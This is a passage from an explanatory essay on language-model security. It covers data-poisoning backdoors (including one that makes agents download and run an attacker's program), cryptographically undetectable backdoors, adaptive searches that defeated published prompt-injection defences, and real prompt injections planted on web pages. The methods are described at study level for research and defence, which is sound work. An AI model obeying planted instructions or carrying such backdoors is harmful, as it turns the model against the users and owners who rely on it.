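Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and the other half, all from the two smaller sizes, on either half or double that amount.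 They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These taught the model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues note that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the smaller proportion of poisoned text.

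They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Two later papers reported similar results:

- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used poisoning to make models leak their training data. A hundred poisoned examples were about as effective in a set of 10,000 as in one of 2,500.
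- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. Those 90 examples, in a set of 24,500, were enough to make over 90% of attacks succeed when the trigger was present.

Whether a poisoning attack works depends on the batch size and the proportion of clean examples, as well as the number of poisoned ones. A computer processes training examples in batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each batch. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) planted a habit of answering in German. With batches of 128, this took about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, and 400 were too few. Runs with batches of 64 or fewer produced no German. Even models trained only on poisoned examples hardly picked up the habit, so the attack worked best with moderate dilution.

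### From gibberish to harmful actions

Anthropic describes its joint study with the two British institutes as a test of simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, such as producing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated way of stealing data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant.

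A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean post-training data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when it saw a trigger. In the most successful version, the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name.

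The team gave the agent 32 tries at each task and counted a success if it issued the harmful command at least once. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model did so on 92.7% of tasks, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without a trigger and did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so an owner who checked only for accuracy would have found nothing wrong. However, the largest model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

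Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents that produced gibberish in the other study contained about 420,000. When they tried about 500,000 tokens, spread over 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of tasks in a single training run. So roughly the amount of poison that reliably planted gibberish was barely enough to plant a harmful command that survived post-training. The attack succeeded more often on larger models in these experiments, but nobody has published a test of it on a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

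Attackers may be able to supply the larger amounts of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), another attack could poison 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million web images for about $60.

### Finding and removing the poison

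Data poisoning is an exception to the premise that the defender commits first. Souly and colleagues point out that a poisoner must choose the documents before the developer acts. The developer can inspect both the data and the finished model before releasing it. This is an advantage if the developer knows what to look for among billions of documents.

Developers can also record where their data came from. Neal Ziring of the US National Security Agency warned in a CSET article that malicious examples can slip in if developers do not track the origin and integrity of their data. These records help most with data from known suppliers and less with pages by anonymous authors. Hu and colleagues also found that poison written as ordinary prose worked much better than poison written as conversations, which would be easier to filter out.

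An audit of the finished model can find some backdoors. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run, when the auditor already knew which task the attacker had targeted. Among the 53 models where the attack worked at least 60% of the time, it detected 45 to 49. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. Such a test is worth running, but a pass would not show that a model is clean.

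If an audit finds a backdoor, the owner can train the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In the agent experiment, clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. The most reliable remedy is to delete the poisoned documents and retrain from scratch, if the developer can find them all and afford to retrain.

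### A backdoor that no test can find

Companies also buy models, and the seller may be dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

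Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the firm can hide such a backdoor from anyone who can only send the model inputs and read its answers. Their method uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In simplified form, if $h$ is the honest model, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

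The two models differ only on applications with a valid signature. To find even one such application, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in a reasonable time. This method works for any model and would also work for any conventional program, but someone who could read the program would have a good chance of spotting the signature check.

The more striking result holds even when the bank can see everything, including the parameters and the training data. It applies to a type of model called *random Fourier features*, in which training begins with a large set of random numbers. The dishonest firm runs the normal training procedure on the normal data, but it draws those numbers from a distribution with a pattern hidden along a secret direction. The numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know the direction. Someone who knows it can change the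 model's answer by moving an input slightly along it.

This proof assumes that it is hard to tell truly random data from data with a hidden pattern of this kind, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. A fast way to solve it would also solve certain problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that mathematicians have long tried and failed to solve quickly. Cryptography intended to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. If the assumption is false, the proof fails, and much of that cryptography might fail too.

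The result holds only under narrow conditions, so it does not rule out checking models in general. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note that the 2022 constructions for a fully visible model work only for networks with one hidden layer. In the lattice-based one, an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the backdoor's, so the key gives its owner no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to a class of deep networks in which the key does give an advantage, but the first layer must consist of fixed random numbers. Another construction covers language models but relies on a cryptographic technique that remains impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026).

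These proofs also concern a dishonest trainer, who has more control than someone who plants text on a website. Kaneko proved that a poisoner who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples cannot get the same cryptographic protection. If the training procedure can learn the attacker's trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The defender still has to obtain examples that contain the trigger, perhaps from red teaming or after an incident, and the proof assumes that the training inputs are typical of those on which the backdoor will later be used.

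Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the firm had used them properly, although producing this proof takes much more computing than ordinary training. The bank could also add noise to each application, as in randomised smoothing, but this works only if it knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A little further training would not be enough, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

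### Where models are easier to fix

Conventional software is harder to defend than the comparison so far suggests, because many owners don't install updates. Programmers fixed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, in April 2014, but in January 2017 the search engine Shodan still found about 200,000 vulnerable services on the internet.

A company that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer at once, as OpenAI did when it retrained its browser agent. It can also put a filter in front of the model within hours of learning of an attack, without retraining the model. The filter may miss a reworded version of the attack, but it can stop criminals from copying a published one while the company works on a better fix. For a single known attack, a filter may protect users sooner than a perfect patch that half of them never install.

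This advantage comes from hosting, so conventional software that runs on its owner's servers has it too. The library company could fix every library's search page in an afternoon if it ran all the websites itself. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and their fine-tuned copies may need different fixes.

Fast updates can also create an opening for attackers. One defence against jailbreaks collects reported examples, generates many variations and retrains a filter on them. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines how an attacker could exploit this by submitting poisoned examples. Because the system generates variations of each submission, 18 submissions could supply up to 1% of the filter's training data in the set-up studied. A company can reduce the risk by checking submissions before using them, but this slows its response.

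Conventional software can be poisoned too. The CSET article points out that malicious contributors have slipped harmful code into open-source projects. In 2024, a contributor planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. An engineer found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become slightly slow. Linux distributors then went back to an earlier version.

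Model developers also save earlier versions during training, and could go back to one saved before the model was trained on any poisoned text. But if the poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, as in the experiments, the last clean version may be from so early that the developer has to repeat nearly all of the training.

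## How well do defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

A company that cannot remove a weakness from its model can still try to block attacks, for example with a filter, a warning in the prompt or extra training. Developers often report that these defences stop nearly all attacks. Such a result means more if the attackers in the test knew about the defence.

### Why the order of play matters

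Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a significant advantage when the attacker goes first. If the attacker always uses the same procedure to make malicious inputs, the defender can collect thousands of these inputs and train a model to handle them. But if the defender goes first, the attacker can study the finished model and search for inputs it handles badly.

A small example shows how much this matters. Attack A gets past filter 1 but not filter 2, attack B gets past filter 2 but not filter 1, and a company can run only one filter. If the attacker has to choose first, the company picks the filter that stops the attack. If the company chooses first, the attacker always gets through. In general, let $s(a, d)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$. Then

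$$\max_a \min_d \, s(a,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a \, s(a,d)$$

The left side is the attacker's best result when the attacker commits first, and the right side is the attacker's best result when the defender commits first. In the example, they are 0 and 1.

In a test that uses a fixed list of known attacks, the attacker moves first and cannot respond to the defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat.

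Several teams working on image classifiers built detectors that used statistics to tell doctored pictures from ordinary ones, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that got past ten of them. According to Schwinn and colleagues, later tests exposed flaws in most defences that lacked a mathematical guarantee. Those tests often used standard attacks that already existed when the defence was published, so its designers could have found the flaw themselves.

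### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

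Three of the defences change the prompt. They include spotlighting, which marks text by its source, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Three others train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate model as a filter, and two rely on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

All the attacks follow the same loop: propose a text, score how well it worked, keep the best attempts and revise them. The team used four families of search:

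- Gradient methods calculate from the model's parameters which words to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for progress.
- Evolutionary search asks a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, while another model grades them from 1 to 10.
- Human attackers revise their attempts by hand. The team held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

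The team attacked each defence with the methods that seemed most likely to work. For prompt injection it mostly used AgentDojo, a standard test in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with an evolutionary search limited to 800 queries per scenario. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. The median covers only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

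| Model | Added defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt sandwiching | 4% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
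| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

Nasr and colleagues report that attack success against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under adaptive search. That describes the MetaSecAlign rows fairly well, but results depend heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro already did badly against the fixed attack, and GPT-5 Mini resisted a good share of the adaptive ones. The team believes a bigger search would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not run one. The row for GPT-5 Mini with no added defence may be the most useful to anyone reading a safety claim, because the model scored perfectly on the fixed test, yet adaptive search succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios.

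An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, planted text is probably responsible. Against Llama 3.3 70B with this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked. When given the paper and the details of the program, it found planted text that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

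Training on known attacks did no better, although MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues compare this failure with early work on image models, where training on a fixed set of altered images also failed. Only adversarial training, which keeps generating new attacks as the model learns, made models meaningfully more robust, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

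As a group, people were still better attackers than the search program. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the program.

Most individual submissions failed. For a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the MELON defence cut the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. For a version of GPT-5, however, the rate was slightly higher with MELON (2.4%) than without it (1.9%). Contestants were not told which defence they faced, if any, so these figures may understate how often informed attackers could succeed.

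Nasr and colleagues did not try to rank the 12 defences, and the results cannot all be compared because the tests and models differed. They mostly tested each defence separately. Their attackers had large computing budgets, and the search program had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a real product might hide. They left out designs in which an agent commits to a plan before reading untrusted text, because most of the test's attacks could not succeed against them.

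The researchers also wanted to learn whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort that would take. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of ordinary processors running for 24 hours should not count as secure in the way that cryptography is. That is a sensible standard for a scientific claim, but a defence that takes a day to break may still be good enough for a shop whose chatbot can reveal only its opening hours.

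### Who has to prove what?

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, describes an unequal burden of proof between attacks and defences. Researchers who claim an attack need to show that it works once, perhaps on one version of one model. Those who claim a defence have to show that it holds across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system much less useful.

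Zhang thinks this helps explain why researchers publish more attacks than defences. In 16 reviews of the field, he counted 644 different papers on attacks and 518 on defences. He also warns that the published record can make attacks look more dangerous than they are. Researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions, and companies may keep their working defences secret.

Testing cannot prove that a defence holds against every attack. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can only fail to show that the defence is broken, so its value depends on how hard the testers tried. Image researchers could check a test by letting the attacker change a picture without limit. That should always fool the classifier, so if it didn't, something was wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues noted that this check did not work for language models, because automated attacks on text were so weak. A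 low attack success rate could therefore mean either that the defence was strong or that the attack was weak.

Rando and colleagues think progress is harder on language models than it was on image models. The problems are harder to define because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. They are harder to solve because the best attacks often come from people, and developers cannot automatically generate equally inventive attacks to train against. Results are also harder to evaluate. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model can be wrong or be fooled. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because both miss the same attacks. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

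Recent tests of prompt injection against agents show large improvements, although none of the tested models is immune. In these tests, a program can check whether the agent sent the money or deleted the file, so nobody has to judge how harmful an answer was. The title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, used for the 2026 version of an earlier paper, is therefore too pessimistic for this kind of attack, at least as a description of measured results.

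### What repetition does to a small success rate

Suppose a model resists 999 attacks out of 1,000. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. A company might consider that risk tolerable and limit each account to 100 tries. But an attacker with fifty false accounts gets 5,000 tries, which raises the chance to 99.3%.

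Banning suspicious accounts helps, but by how much depends on how quickly the company notices. Let $q$ be the chance that a failed try gets the account banned. The chance that one account succeeds before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If $q$ is 1%, each account has about a 9% chance of succeeding, and an attacker with fifty accounts again succeeds about 99% of the time. If $q$ is 10%, each account has about a 1% chance, and an attacker with fifty accounts succeeds 39% of the time. The attacker would then need about 460 accounts to reach 99%.

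Attackers may not need accounts to carry out prompt injection. Anthropic notes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that a single piece of malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. Each agent that visits the page gives the attacker another try.

Attackers can also make repeated attempts against conventional software, but defenders can often make $p$ so small that even thousands of attempts are almost certain to fail. Against a random password of ten letters and digits, 5,000 guesses have less than a one in 100 trillion chance of success. A correctly parameterised query blocks SQL injection however often the attacker tries. An attack success rate of one in 1,000 would be remarkably low for a language model but unacceptably high for a login page.

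### Success rates measured on recent models

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can mislead. The table compares measured success rates with the formula's predictions. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from its system card, as reported by VentureBeat. The others come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

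| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

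In every row, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If tries succeed 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who makes 100 tries in each scenario will still succeed in only about half of them. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

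Gray Swan built the IPI benchmark with Anthropic, other developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Contestants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic's comparison uses 1,130 of their attacks that worked well across several models. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, though it also published the failures.

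The IPI attacks are a fixed set, so they do not adapt to the defence. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues on the danger of relying on such sets, and also reports adaptive tests. In a coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of the scenarios. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.8 were 7.03% and 23 scenarios.

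Even this attacker had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5 itself. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a programme to pay people to attack Opus 5 directly. But the test favoured the attacker in other ways. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and many failed attempts could give the criminal away.

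A model can also resist attacks well in one setting and badly in another, so a buyer who sees only one result can be misled about the other. Without additional safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in the coding test, but 29.7% succeeded when it was using a web browser.

### How much do extra layers cost the attacker?

Anthropic's products add *probes*, which check material from tools for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the coding test, probes cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the attacker succeeded in 4 scenarios instead of 13.

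The browser results are more impressive. Anthropic combined probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and professional red-teamers' attacks were tried ten times in each of 129 scenarios. The success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 tries. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Mythos 5. If the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes in 129 would still be compatible with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of real scenarios.

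Adding a layer does not always help this much. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an old set of safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. For Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Layers of defence work best when they fail for unrelated reasons. If 4% of attacks fool the model, and each of two further layers misses a tenth of the attacks that reach it, only 0.04% get through all three. But an adaptive attacker can search for a text that beats all the layers, and then their miss rates can't simply be multiplied. Anthropic says the attackers in its adaptive tests refined their attacks against the model, but doesn't say whether they could also practise against the full set of browser safeguards.

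Nasr and colleagues ran their search program directly against combinations of a hardened model and a filter. Adding the filter PIGuard to the hardened model MetaSecAlign reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 64% and raised the median number of queries per successful attack from 37 to 93. But the agent also completed only 38% of its ordinary tasks, down from 73%.

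## Do real attackers exploit models, or is ordinary software still the weak point?

The research teams that broke language-model defences were testing whether it was possible. A criminal with a fake bank page only wants it to get past a filter and reach some customers before somebody takes it down, so any trick that works is good enough, including one that no researcher would bother to publish.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of how real attackers behave. Many attacks in research papers use gradients, calculated from a model's parameters, to choose how to change an input. The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

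Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses machine learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages and left them for human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found decades-old tricks that still worked on a modern model. They published screenshots of 100 of these evasive pages.

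This sample contains only pages that made the detector hesitate. A page that fooled the detector completely would have passed as harmless and never reached the experts. The incident database has a similar gap, since people can report only the attacks they notice. When the team presented the paper, it answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that watch computer networks for intruders, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence rather than reporting a new search.

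### Why guessing is often enough

Facebook's spam detection shows what an attacker faces outside a laboratory. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different messages to see which get through. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The final decision draws on several layers and is not immediate, so a spammer cannot easily tell what caused a message to be detected.

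In a 2021 contest, attackers had to get phishing pages past a detector without seeing inside it. They could change a page's code but had to keep its appearance (CUJO AI, *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, 2021). The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so a criminal who is short of time might prefer the third-placed team's attack.

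Researchers rarely measure the money and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. The team sees value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since most real attackers are in that group.

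### What outsiders can reach

An attacker also needs some way to reach the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what an outsider could see or change in their systems. A quarter said outsiders had no access to the model, its training data, its inputs or its outputs. Only 4.1% said an outsider could both obtain the model and send it inputs, as Lohn could in the Healy Hall attack. The share rises to 34.6% if the attacker doesn't need a copy of the model.

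The table compares the number of queries an outsider could send with the number that published attacks needed. The papers come from two existing reviews, one on evasion and one on model extraction.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Evasion papers | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
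| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Few companies set their limit at the number of queries that most of the attacks needed, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, and about 24% of the practitioners allowed more than 1,000. A limit of 100 queries might not protect a language model either. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful prompt injection took between 13 and 93 queries, depending on the model and its defences.

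Research on data poisoning seemed to make even more generous assumptions about what attackers can do. In 13 of 16 papers from another review, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three even more. Yet 72% of the practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data. That makes these attacks look impractical, but less so for language models, because in later experiments Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents, a tiny fraction of 1% of the training data. Restricting access to the finished dataset also helps less if the data came from the internet. Among practitioners whose training data was closed to outsiders, about one in ten had taken more than three-quarters of it from public sources. Almost half of all the practitioners fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, so an attacker could poison those models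 instead.

Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible in at least some real systems. They suggest that so few incidents were known partly because only a small share of systems may have been exposed. Their figures are self-reported, come disproportionately from Europe and date from the spring and summer of 2023. The survey also excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so its results reflect practice before companies began connecting chatbots to their email.

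### When is a sturdier model worth its price?

A business might still want a robust model as insurance. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, advises most companies against this and gives a simple model of the costs.

Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of its inputs that come from attackers, and $z$ the accuracy that the company would lose by switching to a robust model. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attackers' inputs only as often as on anyone else's. Rearranging their equation, the two models cost the same when

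$$z = \frac{A\,p\,c_a}{(1-p)\,c_n + p\,c_a}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z = Ap$. If the standard model is 95% accurate and attackers send 1% of the inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, staying above 94.05%. In Bunzel's comparison of image classifiers, robust models lost 3.5 to 17.5 points on average. Raff and colleagues say robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

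The result depends heavily on how much a successful attack costs the company. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the company can accept a loss of almost 9 points of accuracy. At a hundred times the cost, it can accept a loss of 48 points, and the robust model is easily the better choice. Raff and colleagues recognise that such differences are realistic. A lender that approves an unsuitable but honest borrower may get some of the money back, while a fraudster may have moved it to a country that won't help recover it.

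The equation also treats $p$ as a fixed number. Attackers will use a trick more once they discover that it works, so a company that sees few attacks today cannot assume it will still see few after the first success. Raff and colleagues set most of these probabilities by judgement, because nobody has good measurements. They consider some attacks improbable because an easier method exists. For example, someone could alter medical scans to change a model's diagnosis, but anyone with the access to do that could more easily change the patient's record.

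They then examined eight attacks that others had described as practical or real. In several, the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal or no obvious reason to try. One study used a printed patch on a hat to hide the wearer from face recognition, but such an obvious patch might draw more attention. A face-recognition company exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service. That leak would have made attacks on the model much easier, but it began as an ordinary security failure.

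In one of the eight cases, criminals took $77 million from real victims. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained the money with false invoices. They did attack a model, but with faked faces rather than carefully calculated pixels. Raff and colleagues would have prevented it by changing the process, for example by registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key. In another case, the makers of the antivirus product Cylance had few alternatives to a more robust model, because anyone could install the product at home and study it.

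Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also warn that if a company improves only its conventional security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They doubted that anyone would copy a model by collecting its answers when building one would be easier, but Anthropic has since accused three competitors of doing this with about 24,000 fake accounts. The accusation is untested, but if it is true, companies with the skill to build their own models still found copying worthwhile.

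### The cheapest way in

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the cryptographer Schneier expects most attackers to get in through the computer that holds a model, its network, or the passwords people choose. A sticker can make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit, but he thinks it would be far easier to break into the computer and swap the labels for the two signs. The model would still recognise both signs perfectly, but the software would report the wrong one, so the attack would work even on a model that no sticker could fool. Evtimov and colleagues likewise found that attackers of deployed systems had methods other than adversarial examples.

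He compares this with encryption. Mathematicians have found weaknesses in many ciphers, but outside academic papers, attackers mostly bypass the cipher because the software and people around it are much less secure.

A record of attacks made mostly with stolen passwords helps defenders decide what to fix first, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would hold up. Suppose an attacker can get a company's records for $500 with a stolen password, $3,000 through an unpatched server, or $10,000 by fooling the company's AI assistant. Making the assistant ten times harder to fool doesn't protect the records, because the attacker will still buy the password. But if the company fixes its passwords and servers, the assistant becomes the cheapest way in, and an attacker who used to buy passwords can switch to it.

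Attackers weigh risk and time as well as money. Schneier notes that attacking a model through its normal inputs is much safer than breaking into a network, because the attacker is using the system as intended. Such an attack may also work on many targets at once, whereas a hacker has to spend time on each one. When he wrote the essay, Schneier expected machine-learning security to mature as cryptography had, leaving the surrounding software as the weakest link. Agents complicate that prediction because they let an attacker use a model to reach the surrounding software.

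### Have agents changed the attackers' choice?

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) looked for real attacks on models by searching the public web for planted instructions. It used Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. The team searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used the Gemini model to judge whether each one looked out of place, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

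Many of the real prompt injections Google found were harmless. Some website owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, or to add useful context to a summary. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business or to leave the site alone. A small number of injections tried to steal data and several tried to delete files on the user's computer, but Google judged these crude and unlikely to succeed. The people behind them mostly seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. The more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025 hardly appeared.

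The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The search missed most social media, private email and any attack with unfamiliar wording. It counted attempts, so it cannot show how many agents followed the malicious instructions. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents can now do more for an attacker who manipulates them and AI has made attacks cheaper to prepare.

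Reports from the following months are also good evidence that criminals are interested in attacking AI agents, but much weaker evidence that anyone has lost money. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way.

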